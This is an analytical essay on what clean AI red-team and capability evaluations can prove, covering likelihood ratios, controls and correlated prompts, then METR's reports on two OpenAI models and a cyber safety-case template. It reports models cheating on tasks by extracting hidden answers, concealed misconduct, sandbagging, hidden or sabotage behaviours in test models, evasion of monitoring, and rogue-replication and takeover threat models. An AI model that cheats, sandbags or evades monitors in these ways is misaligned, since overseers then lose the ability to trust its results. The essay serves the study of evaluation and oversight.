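An interval around a score describes how often a model might succeed at tasks like those in the test. An assessor deciding whether to release the model also needs to know how much the result should change her belief that it is dangerous. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates this for red-team tests in which nothing harmful happened. The paper is a July 2026 preprint from the research group of apisec, a company that sells API security testing and might benefit from the conclusion that skilled red-teaming can be worth far more than a fixed list of prompts. But the mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and readers can check it by hand. The calculations show what evaluators must know before a clean result means much.

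### The likelihood ratio of a null result

Suppose evaluators run a test n times, for example by sending the model n harmful requests. Let q1 be the probability that one run elicits harm from a dangerous model, and q0 the probability that it elicits harm from an acceptable one. In an inability argument, "harm" here means success at a dangerous proxy task.

A dangerous model comes through one run clean with probability 1 − q1, and through n independent runs with probability (1 − q1)^n. For an acceptable model, the probability is (1 − q0)^n. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio of a null result:

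[(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)]^n

AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a dangerous model responds harmfully to 0.1% of such prompts, it has a 59% chance of giving no harmful responses on the whole set, so a clean result is weak evidence of safety. If an acceptable model responds harmfully to 0.05%, the clean result has a likelihood ratio of (0.999/0.9995)^520, or 0.77, and an assessor who began at even odds would still put the probability of danger at 43.5%.

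Kaur measures evidence in bits, where each bit of reassurance halves the odds of danger, so a likelihood ratio of 0.77 is about 0.38 bits. An evaluation's "evidential ceiling" is the most that a single result could move the odds within a given testing budget. With a fixed set of prompts, the most reassuring result possible is no harm at all, so the likelihood ratio above sets the ceiling on reassurance.

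When both rates are low, reaching a target ratio τ takes roughly −ln τ / (q1 − q0) prompts. The table gives Kaur's exact figures, which assume that an acceptable model does harm half as often as a dangerous one.

| Reduction in the odds of danger | Dangerous model's harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 138 prompts | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| 10 times | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| 100 times | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

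AdvBench is therefore large enough to shift the odds tenfold if dangerous models do harm on 1% of prompts, but far too small if they do harm on only 0.01%. Even 100,000 prompts could not halve the odds at harm rates below about 0.0014%. Kaur argues that in such cases developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

If we assume that acceptable models never do harm, a tenfold shift at the 1% rate takes 230 prompts instead of 458. This assumption is often better for an inability argument, where the claim may be that the model cannot do the task at all.

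Evaluators can also learn more from each prompt by recording how likely the model was to misbehave, not just whether it did. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) used these probabilities to predict how often a model would receive especially bad queries in deployment when the evaluation contained none. The forecast depends on extrapolating correctly from the worst queries seen so far. A method that assumed a log-normal distribution moderately underestimated the extremes, so it greatly underestimated how often bad queries would occur.

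Kaur also makes the surprising claim that, for common harms, a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure. With 520 prompts and a dangerous model whose harm rate is 1%, a clean result provides 3.8 bits of evidence and a single failure provides 2.8. But at that rate a single failure is also evidence of safety, because a dangerous model would produce about five failures on average and an acceptable one between two and three. A single failure points towards danger and is still weaker evidence than a clean result only when the dangerous model's harm rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. Kaur notes that a single failure can be evidence of safety, but the paper's abstract omits this.

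### What a campaign is worth

The same formula covers adaptive red-teaming, in which testers change their approach as they learn how the model responds. Suppose a campaign has a 90% chance of eliciting harm from a dangerous model and a 10% chance with an acceptable one. If it finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. That is 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is acceptable, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts provide at the rates in the AdvBench example. An assessor who began at even odds would end with a 10% probability that the model is dangerous.

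The campaign is informative because the two rates are far apart. If it also had an 85% chance of eliciting harm from an acceptable model, five clean campaigns together would provide only 2.9 bits. If both rates were 90%, clean results would provide no information, however many campaigns the testers ran. An assessor can't interpret a failed attack if the red team reports only how often its attacks succeed. Kaur chose these rates for illustration, and they don't describe any published procedure.

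An adaptive campaign counts as one trial, however many messages it contains. An expert who sends 100 messages, choosing each based on the last reply, may use all 100 to pursue one bad idea. Treating each message as an independent trial with the campaign's likelihood ratio of 1/9 would give a combined ratio of (1/9)^100. To run a second trial, the team has to start again with a different tester or random seed and carry nothing over. Even then, two testers who share tools may fail for the same reason.

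Ordinary benchmarks can also leave it unclear what counts as a trial. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. Treating each prompt as a trial gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. The rate per response is more relevant to a claim about deployment, because users receive individual responses, but readers cannot calculate it from the card.

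### Measuring q1 and q0

Evaluators cannot estimate q1 from the model under test, because they don't yet know whether it is dangerous. They need a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability, to measure how often the procedure reveals it. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the rate.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes one way to build models with a hidden capability. Researchers train a model to show a capability only when the prompt contains a password, then test whether someone without the password can recover the capability. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to judge the model's answers, often worked too but was less reliable.

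The measured detection rate depends heavily on the models used as the control. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an automated investigator on 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russian interests, and to avoid confessing them. The investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best additional tool. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The groups differed only in how the researchers had instilled the behaviours and trained the models to hide them.

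These were hidden tendencies, not dangerous capabilities, but capability evaluators face the same choice of control. If the procedure never raised a false alarm, one clean audit would have a likelihood ratio of 0.49 with the easier controls and 0.78 with the harder ones. Sheshadri and colleagues did not measure false alarms. Their investigator always listed ten possible behaviours, and a grader checked whether the true one was among them.

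An average detection rate can also exaggerate the value of repeated tests. Using ordinary chat, the investigator identified a model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but its habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. The average detection rate is 60%, and at that rate the probability that five independent audits all miss is 1%. If the model is equally likely to have either behaviour, and each behaviour keeps its own detection rate, the probability is nearly 11%, because a model whose behaviour is missed in the first audit probably has the one that is harder to find.

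To estimate q0, evaluators need negative controls, which are models they know to be acceptable. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of control to test Anthropic's own audit. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two benign ones. A human auditor working with an automated agent correctly classified all five. The agent alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because its summary of about 2,100 transcripts left out the incriminating ones.

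Five models are too few to establish either rate. With 95% confidence in each bound, q1 could be as low as 37% given three detections out of three, and q0 could be as high as 78% given no false alarms in two. Treutlein and colleagues also had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test would be harder to catch, so using a q1 measured on overt saboteurs would make its clean result look more reassuring than it is.

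### Correlated prompts

Prompts that reword the same request are not independent trials. Statisticians allow for such families of prompts with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between their results. The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts are worth about 153 independent ones.

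The correlation between related questions varies widely across benchmarks. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied a mathematics benchmark that generates many variants of a school problem from each template. The correlation between variants was 0.74. The standard deviation of scores between samples was 2.7 percentage points with 100 different templates, compared with 9.2 with ten templates and ten variants of each. On SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, the correlation between tasks from the same code repository was only about 0.04. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance questions with about 45 questions for each underlying rule, has a correlation of about 0.9 and an effective sample size of only about 130.

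The correction can change Kaur's conclusion about AdvBench. At a 1% harm rate, 520 independent clean prompts would reduce the odds of danger by a factor of nearly 14. If the prompts instead come in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1, substituting the effective sample size into the formula reduces the odds by a factor of only four. Kaur warns that this substitution is approximate and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets each family have its own harm rate. That model gives a factor of about six, still short of the tenfold shift.

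Evaluators cannot estimate the correlation from a clean run, because identical results leave no variation to analyse. Qiu shows that they can estimate it from pilot data or data on earlier systems. For a dangerous capability, the earlier systems may also have failed every task, and evaluators would then need positive controls again.

Adding prompts from one family also helps little when their results are strongly correlated, because their effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports an extreme case in which language models rated the same item repeatedly. For the model with the most correlated ratings, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the effective number from 1.116 to 1.123.

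### How much evidence is enough

Kaur derives the required likelihood ratio from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let L be the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Release has the lower expected cost when the odds of danger after testing are no more than 1/L. Since those odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, the ratio must be no higher than:

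τ = 1 / (L × prior odds)

If a dangerous release is 100 times as bad as a delay and the assessor starts at even odds, τ is 0.01. At a 1% harm rate, that takes 915 clean prompts. If the assessor instead starts with a 20% probability of danger, the prior odds are 1 to 4, so τ is 0.04 and 639 clean prompts are enough.

The number of clean prompts required rises slowly with the stakes. Starting from even odds, it doubles from 915 to 1,829 if a dangerous release is 10,000 times as bad as a delay instead of 100 times. Each independent clean prompt reduces the odds by the same factor, so doubling the number of prompts squares the total reduction factor.

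The cost ratio is a value judgement, and a developer has a reason to set it low if the developer bears the cost of delay while the public bears most of the harm. Kaur wants developers to publish the cost ratio and the prior odds with the test results, so that outsiders can at least dispute them.

### Capability under any elicitation

One of Kaur's claims seems to conflict with the figures for campaigns. Kaur argues that a null result has a likelihood ratio of about 1 "whatever n is" if the question is whether any elicitation procedure could make a model produce a harmful output. Kaur's reason is that harmful outputs are rare, so even a capable model would nearly always produce a clean result. But a single reproduced success would be strong evidence of capability.

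Taken literally, this is wrong for any fixed success rate above zero. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has a 1% chance of failing 46,000 independent attempts. The claim is right about a capability the procedure would never reveal, such as one that depends on a tool the evaluators didn't provide. In that case q1 is zero, and a clean result is certain whether or not the model is capable.

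The campaign figures rest on the opposite assumption, that the 90% detection rate applies to the model under test. An assessor seldom knows which assumption is right, so the likelihood ratio has to allow both for a capability that the tests would probably reveal and for one that they would miss every time.

Kaur comes close to this point when discussing sandbagging. If a model adopts a single strategy once it detects a test, and every result depends on that strategy, then the results together carry no more information than the strategy does. Kaur doesn't quantify this limit, but a simple version takes only a few lines to derive.

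### The limit set by shared failure

Suppose that if the model is capable, there is a probability s that a shared failure makes all the tests misleading. The model may be sandbagging, or every test may use the same poor scaffold. A clean result is then certain. With probability 1 − s the tests work, and each independently reveals the capability with probability q, so the chance of n clean tests is (1 − q)^n. Weighting the two cases gives the probability that a capable model produces a null result:

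s + (1 − s)(1 − q)^n

If an incapable model can never succeed, it always produces a null result, and this expression is also the likelihood ratio. As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first doesn't change, so the ratio can never fall below s.

The table gives a hypothetical assessor's probability that the model is capable after different numbers of clean tests. She starts at 20%, and her tests, when they work, each have a 30% chance of revealing the capability.

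| Clean tests | s = 0 | s = 1% | s = 10% | s = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.0% | 4.2% | 5.9% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 0.9% | 3.0% | 7.4% |
| 20 | 0.02% | 0.3% | 2.5% | 7.0% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 0.2% | 2.4% | 7.0% |

With s at 10%, ten clean tests reduce the probability that the model is capable from 20% to 3.0%, and further tests of the same kind cannot reduce it below 2.4%. An assessor who ignored shared failure would report 0.7% after ten tests, less than a quarter of the correct figure. If the model is capable despite the ten clean results, there is an 80% chance that a shared failure hid the capability, up from 10% before testing.

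At that stage, checking the tests is more useful than adding to them. Ten more clean tests would lower the 3.0% to 2.5%, while evidence that halved s to 5% would lower it to 1.9%.

The limit can also make Kaur's evidence threshold impossible to meet. For the assessor with a 20% prior and a cost ratio of 100, the likelihood ratio has to fall to 0.04. If s is 10%, the ratio never falls below 0.1, so no number of clean tests would justify release. She would have to show that s is below 4%, find a different kind of evidence, or add safeguards that reduce the harm a capable model could do.

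Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same limit in cryptography. Encryption software often checks whether a number is prime with a test that wrongly accepts a composite number at most a quarter of the time. Repeating the test k times should reduce the error to (1/4)^k, and designers aim for 2^-128. But a memory fault could make the program accept every number. If the fault has probability p, the error is (1/4)^k × (1 − p) + p, which never falls below p. They estimated p at about 2.6 × 10^-13 after the program has spent a month in ordinary memory, roughly 2^80 times the designers' target. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) makes a related point about particle physics experiments, where a calculated probability of disaster holds only if the main argument behind it is sound.

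Confidence can fall as agreeing results accumulate, as it did in Salako and Zhao's model of clustered tests. In Gunn and colleagues' example of a police line-up, guilt and innocence start out equally likely, and there is a 1% chance that the line-up is biased against the suspect. The probability of guilt peaks at about 94% after three unanimous witnesses and then declines, because real witnesses seldom all agree, so further agreement suggests bias.

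That can happen if acceptable models sometimes succeed and the fault hides their successes too, as broken test software would. It can't happen in the table above, where an incapable model always fails and a long run of failures is therefore never suspicious. Suppose instead that an acceptable model has a 5% chance of success on each test and s is 10% for both kinds of model. The probability of danger falls from 20% to 4.6% after 12 clean tests, but rises back to 13% after 50. Evaluators can detect broken software by including some easy tasks that any model should pass, but this won't expose a sandbagging model that fails only the dangerous tasks.

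Evaluators cannot estimate s from clean tests on the target model, because the results look the same whether the tests work or not. They could estimate it by running the full set of tests on many different positive controls and counting how many escape detection completely. To show with 95% confidence that s is below 10%, they would need the tests to expose all of 29 independently built controls, or all of 74 to show that it is below 4%. AuditBench's 56 models would count as fewer than 56 independent controls, because they share 14 behaviours and a few training methods. The controls would also have to hide their capabilities in the ways that real models might, and *Password-Locked Models* acknowledges that its own controls may differ from failures that arise naturally.

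## METR's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol reports: when the measurement itself is in doubt

Evaluators can rarely measure the chance that one fault has spoiled all their tests. METR faced this problem in its reports on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. For Codex-Max, METR had a usable estimate and had to decide how far to adjust it. For Sol, the estimate changed more than twentyfold depending on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated, so METR relied on other evidence.

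### From a time horizon to a risk judgement

METR considered two developments that could lead to an AI takeover. The first is automated AI research, in which AI makes researchers more than ten times faster. The second is rogue replication, in which a system acquires the resources to run independently of people and avoids shutdown. Either could happen inside a company before it releases a model, so METR tried to bound what OpenAI might build over the next six months.

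METR put Codex-Max's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then extrapolated in three steps:

1. It resampled its data many times, each time estimating the model's horizon and the growth rate for OpenAI's models.
2. It shifted the starting point back 60 days, in case OpenAI had been using a similar model internally before the release.
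3. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the projections.

This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most other extrapolation methods would give less than 20 hours, and used 20 hours as its ceiling. The ceiling is more than seven times the measured horizon, but the margin allows for future progress, not for poor elicitation.

At that ceiling, a system would fail at least half the time on tasks that take an expert more than 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash game by interacting with it. METR expected the horizon for 80% success to be about four times shorter. It argued that a tenfold speed-up would require nearly full automation of engineering, because in some areas reviewing and correcting an AI's code takes more than a tenth of the time it takes to write it. Rogue replication would require high reliability against opponents such as fraud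 investigators. METR concluded that the risk was very low if the trend held. It judged a 20-hour horizon too short for either danger but did not say at what horizon either would begin.

METR acknowledged that its extrapolation excludes breaks in the trend. If horizons double every four months, 2 hours 42 minutes becomes about 11 hours after eight months (the six-month forecast plus the 60-day shift). If they double every two months, it becomes 43 hours. Progress at Anthropic may have sped up by roughly that much. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on the company's own benchmark index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This shows that even a six-month forecast can depend heavily on the trend holding, although the index doesn't measure time horizons and Anthropic's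 progress doesn't refute a forecast about OpenAI.

METR also checked whether its starting estimate was too low. Token budgets above 5 million helped only modestly, and OpenAI's own Codex scaffold seemed to do worse than METR's. Removing seven faulty tasks raised the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. Also counting cheating runs as successes raised it to 5 hours 15 minutes, with an upper limit of 17.4 hours. METR called this "far from concerning", but it did not report an extrapolation from the higher figure. If the worst case rose in proportion to the starting estimate, it would be about 26 hours, above the 20-hour ceiling. These changes deliberately favor the model, because METR was confident that the cheating was real and had looked for faulty tasks only among the model's failures. Even so, the 20-hour ceiling leaves less room for measurement error than it appears to.

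### Treating benchmark scores as upper bounds

In its 2024 protocol, METR added a safety margin because tests might understate what a model can do. For Codex-Max, it adjusted in the opposite direction, treating benchmark results as rough upper bounds on real-world capability because real work is messier than METR's self-contained, automatically scored tasks. Agents that could solve hour-long coding problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. METR had also found in early 2025 that experienced open-source developers gained little or no speed from AI.

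Later evidence mostly supports METR's view for ordinary research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of its own research tasks lasting two to four hours, and 35% of those lasting four to eight. In June, METR's standard scoring had put GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at about 11 hours, and a model with that horizon should complete more than half of the tasks in both groups. The comparison is loose because OpenAI used different tasks and estimated their length itself. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None of the six, including the two that lead Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is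 growing.

But evidence about real-world use goes out of date. In the pilot study in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. An assessor can't assume that the disappointing results of early 2025 apply to later models.

A benchmark can also overstate how well a model does on messy work, while poor elicitation understates what the model could do on the benchmark. Suppose a model has a measured horizon of four hours, which better elicitation would raise to eight. If messy conditions halve the eight-hour horizon, the real-world horizon is four hours and the measurement is still an upper bound. If they cut it by only a quarter, the real-world horizon is six hours and the measurement is too low. METR's reasoning therefore holds only if messiness reduces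 the horizon by at least as much as better elicitation would raise it.

That was probably true for Codex-Max and automated research, because METR's checks found only modest gaps and the activity in question is everyday research. The reasoning is weaker for rogue replication, where a system could choose its opportunities and make many attempts. However, early failures might alert the people trying to stop it.

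### What OpenAI's assertions are worth

METR could not check some of its assumptions from outside OpenAI, so it asked the company about them. It published a summary of the answers, said it had not independently verified them, and assumed they were true.

| What METR assumed | What OpenAI asserted |
|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to hide information or mislead evaluators | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
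| The model was not much better than earlier ones at sandbagging or tampering | The capabilities METR measured fitted the trend in effective training compute, and OpenAI had no particular reason to think the reasoning was harder to monitor |
| METR's results matched OpenAI's own evidence | OpenAI knew of no evidence directly contradicting them, and had shared any tools or techniques known to improve performance drastically |
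| The model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage evidence, safety or security | OpenAI did not rely on it for critical safety work or let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight |
| The assumptions behind the 20-hour ceiling were reasonable | OpenAI had shared confidential information about them |

A company's assertion is strong evidence if the company would rarely make it when it was false. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a training fault has made all the tests misleading. Suppose also that OpenAI would deny the fault 95% of the time if there was none, and 50% of the time if there was one, because it might not know. After a denial, the chance of a fault falls to about 5.5%. If OpenAI would instead deny a real fault only 5% of the time, because it would almost always detect and admit one, the chance falls to about 0.6%. A reliable denial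 can matter more than extra tests, because the chance of a fault that affects every test limits how much reassurance any number of clean results can give.

By that standard, a statement about what OpenAI did in training is stronger evidence than a statement that it knows of nothing to the contrary, which may only mean that nobody looked. Readers can't assess the last assertion in the table at all, because the information is confidential.

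Developers sometimes volunteer information that evaluators need. During the Codex-Max evaluation, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the version under test, and METR based its main results on data collected after that warning. However, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR said it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warned readers not to treat the arrangement as robust formal oversight.

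Giving an evaluator more access doesn't always give the public more evidence. METR saw internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. Relying on METR's judgement is better than relying on a developer's assertion, but readers still can't check the redacted evidence themselves.

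### GPT-5.6 Sol and the runs that cheated

METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

METR calculated the time horizon in three ways. The table compares the results with those for Codex-Max, with 95% intervals in brackets.

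| Treatment of cheating runs | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard) | 2.7 hours (1.25 to 5.8) | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Drop them | – | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | 3.8 hours | Over 270 hours |

For Codex-Max, METR confirmed cheating in only 14 of 385 runs, and the choice of how to count those runs changed the estimate by a factor of about 1.4. For Sol, the factor was at least 24. METR did not consider any of the three Sol figures a robust measurement.

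Counting a cheating run as a failure makes sense when measuring whether the model did the work as instructed. In an inability argument, it can understate the model's capability, because a model that cheats may also be able to solve the task honestly. METR normally runs each task six times. If the model cheats every time, the standard method records six failures. Treating these as independent trials would give a 95% upper bound of 39% on the model's success rate, even though the runs don't show whether it could do the task honestly.

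Dropping those runs avoids wrongly counting them as failures, but it left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which is why the interval became so wide. Counting the runs as successes can overstate the model's ability, because finding an answer in hidden code doesn't show that the model could have produced it. Such a run may show skill at exploiting software, which matters for a cybersecurity case but isn't what this score was designed to measure.

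The best remedy is to fix the environments and run the tasks again. METR also notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions might produce more runs without cheating. Until then, an assessor who needs an upper limit should at least exclude the cheating runs when calculating it. For Sol, that limit is 11,400 hours, which is too high to rule anything out.

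### Relying on the trend

METR nevertheless concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research. It did not believe the model would enable fully automated AI research or meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based these judgments on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

The calculation below uses the trend as a Bayesian prior and combines it with the 71-hour estimate from the honest runs. If the time horizon doubled every four months from Codex-Max's 2.7 hours, it would reach about nine hours by late June 2026. The calculation treats the logarithm of the horizon as normally distributed and sets the measurement error from the lower end of METR's interval, ignoring the much longer upper tail.

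| 95% range of the prior | Median after the test | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 27 hours | 17 hours | 42 hours |
| 0.9 to 90 hours | 34 hours | 135 hours |

Both priors have a median of nine hours, but the wider one gives an upper limit more than three times higher. The test can't establish how much to trust the trend, so the assessor has to justify that trust separately.

A record of accurate forecasts would help most, but METR had been making forward projections for only about eight months when it reported on Codex-Max. It would also help if the trend held under different methods of analysis. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error as large as the variation between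 people would move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate is therefore a firmer basis for a prior than any particular horizon.

The assessor also needs evidence that this model didn't break the trend, such as details of its training compute and methods. The benchmark scores can provide some, if the model didn't cheat on those benchmarks too. Even if it did, unremarkable scores would be reassuring if OpenAI had counted cheating as success, because the true scores could only be lower. If OpenAI had counted cheating as failure, the scores would be as ambiguous as METR's.

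METR's conclusion was easier to support than a limit in hours would have been. If people already use comparable models and research is still far from fully automated, another model of similar strength is unlikely to change that. So METR's judgement was reasonable for June 2026, but METR based it mainly on knowledge of other models. Its own test of Sol could not have ruled out a large jump.

### Five tasks at the top of the range

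Even when models didn't cheat, METR was running out of tasks long enough to test them. In May 2026 it estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

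If a model completed three of five independent tasks, the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from 15% to 95%. An interval that wide barely narrows down the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Repeating the tasks adds less information than the number of runs suggests, because runs of the same task often have the same result. METR found that GPT-5 always completed about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks have a 50% success rate, the correlation between runs of the same task is about 0.67. Six runs of each of five tasks then give only about as much information as seven independent runs.

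None of METR's tasks took longer than 30 hours, so the upper limit of 55 hours depends on the shape of the curve METR fitted. In March, METR (2026) estimated that reasonable alternative curves would lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%, and that the choice of tasks often changed estimates by a factor of two in either direction. Switching to a larger task suite in January, for example, raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and for Claude Opus 4.5 by 11% (METR, 2026).

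The usual curve also assumes that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) relaxed this assumption and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks therefore adds much less difficulty than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases in length. Outside that range the assumption held fairly well, but it can't be tested beyond the longest tasks in the data.

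METR has since extended its tests in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Longer tasks address the shortage of tasks at the top of the range. Open-ended tasks test whether success on easily scored work carries over to work that requires judgement, but they usually need human graders, which makes large samples harder to obtain.

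### Detecting deliberate underperformance

A model that underperforms on purpose could make all of these estimates too low. Researchers have looked for signs of this in the answers. On a multiple-choice test, someone who knows nothing should score near chance, so a score far below chance suggests that they know the right answers and are avoiding them.

Cacioli (2026) tried this approach in *Below-Chance Blindness* on three small language models, using questions with ten options. When told to underperform, none scored significantly below the 10% expected by chance in any of the four subjects. Two largely ignored the instruction, and the third shifted its answers towards the middle options wherever the correct one was. Cacioli suggests looking for such shifts instead. That would require knowing which positions a model normally favours, since one of the three already favoured a particular position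 when answering honestly. The models were also small and following an explicit instruction, so the results are weak evidence of how a frontier model with its own reasons to underperform would behave.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves a more general limit. If a strong model can tell apart every pair of inputs that a weaker model can, it can in principle give the weaker model's answer to every input. An evaluator who sees only the answers then cannot distinguish the two models, however many tests she runs or however well she judges the results, because the likelihood ratio is always 1. A detector that looks for signs of weakness does no better, because it can flag honestly weak models while missing a strong one that imitates a more capable model.

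The proof shows that a perfect imitation exists, but it doesn't show that any current model could produce one. The strong model would need information about how the weaker one behaves and the ability to reproduce that behaviour. An imperfect imitation would leave differences that distinguish the two models, but these would not show that the strong model was hiding something. The result also covers only behaviour. Fine-tuning produces a different model, which may no longer hide the capability. Researchers have also exposed some hidden capabilities by adding noise to a model's weights. Probing a model's internal representations can reveal that it draws a distinction, but a probe that finds none may have missed it.

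Mahran concludes that a safety case based only on behaviour must assume that the model is cooperating. For Codex-Max, METR supported this assumption with OpenAI's assertions about training and with the model's written reasoning. METR examined 81 transcripts through a mix of automated monitoring and human review and found no sign of sandbagging. The monitor had previously caught 79% of artificial examples, but this kind of check works only if the model writes down what it is doing. METR also argued that Codex-Max was too unreliable to deceive evaluators in a sophisticated way. It based this argument on earlier models, so the argument does not depend on a score that Codex-Max might have faked, but it weakens as models improve.

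In the Sol report, METR took some reassurance from how visible the model's misbehaviour was. OpenAI detected incidents of cheating and concealed misconduct and told METR about them, which suggested that OpenAI might also notice more dangerous tendencies. This is stronger evidence that OpenAI would catch clumsy deception than that it would catch skilled deception. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade monitoring. It said that distinguishing evasion from real improvement would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a traditional pre-release evaluation does not provide.

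## A cyber inability argument: how doubt passes up a safety case

METR's conclusions about Codex-Max and Sol depended on test results, trends and OpenAI's assertions, so doubt about any of these weakened the conclusions. A formal safety case sets out such dependencies claim by claim. An assessor can then work out how much of the doubt about each piece of evidence reaches the top claim, and whether a given discount is large enough to cover that doubt.

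In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out this structure for cyberattacks. Their top claim is that deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. They did not put a number on "unacceptable" because they thought nobody could yet reliably evaluate numerical risk thresholds for frontier AI.

### From the top claim to the tests

The template uses a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. Each argument step connects a claim to the narrower claims or the evidence that support it. A step may also need a side claim, which states a condition the step depends on.

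The first step divides cyber risk into conventional and novel attacks. Nobody can write a test for an attack they have not foreseen, so for novel attacks the developer promises to monitor the system after release, revise the safety case if something new appears, and take the system offline in an emergency.

For conventional attacks the developer lists risk models, each made up of an attacker, a method and a target. It tests at least the easiest ones, on the reasoning that a system too weak to help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. In the worked example, a technical non-expert uses the system to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The argument then runs as follows:

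1. The system cannot raise the non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" or above.
2. Two suites of capture-the-flag tasks, in which the solver has to find a hidden string, are good proxies for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.
3. The system scored no higher than the apprentice baseline on these suites.
4. The evaluators brought out the system's abilities adequately, so neither poor elicitation nor sandbagging explains the low score.

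Sparse testing matters at the third claim, which is about the system's score rather than its underlying ability. Suppose apprentices succeed at 20% of the tasks. A system that fails all ten tasks it is given has scored below that baseline, but the exact 95% upper bound on its success rate is 25.9%. If it fails all of 20 tasks, the bound is 13.9%. The third claim is true in both cases, but only the longer test is good evidence that the system is weaker than an apprentice.

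The baseline is uncertain too. If the apprentices' true rate is 12%, even 20 failures are too few. Goemans and colleagues prefer to measure baselines by experiment but warn that study volunteers may lack the motivation or constraints of real attackers.

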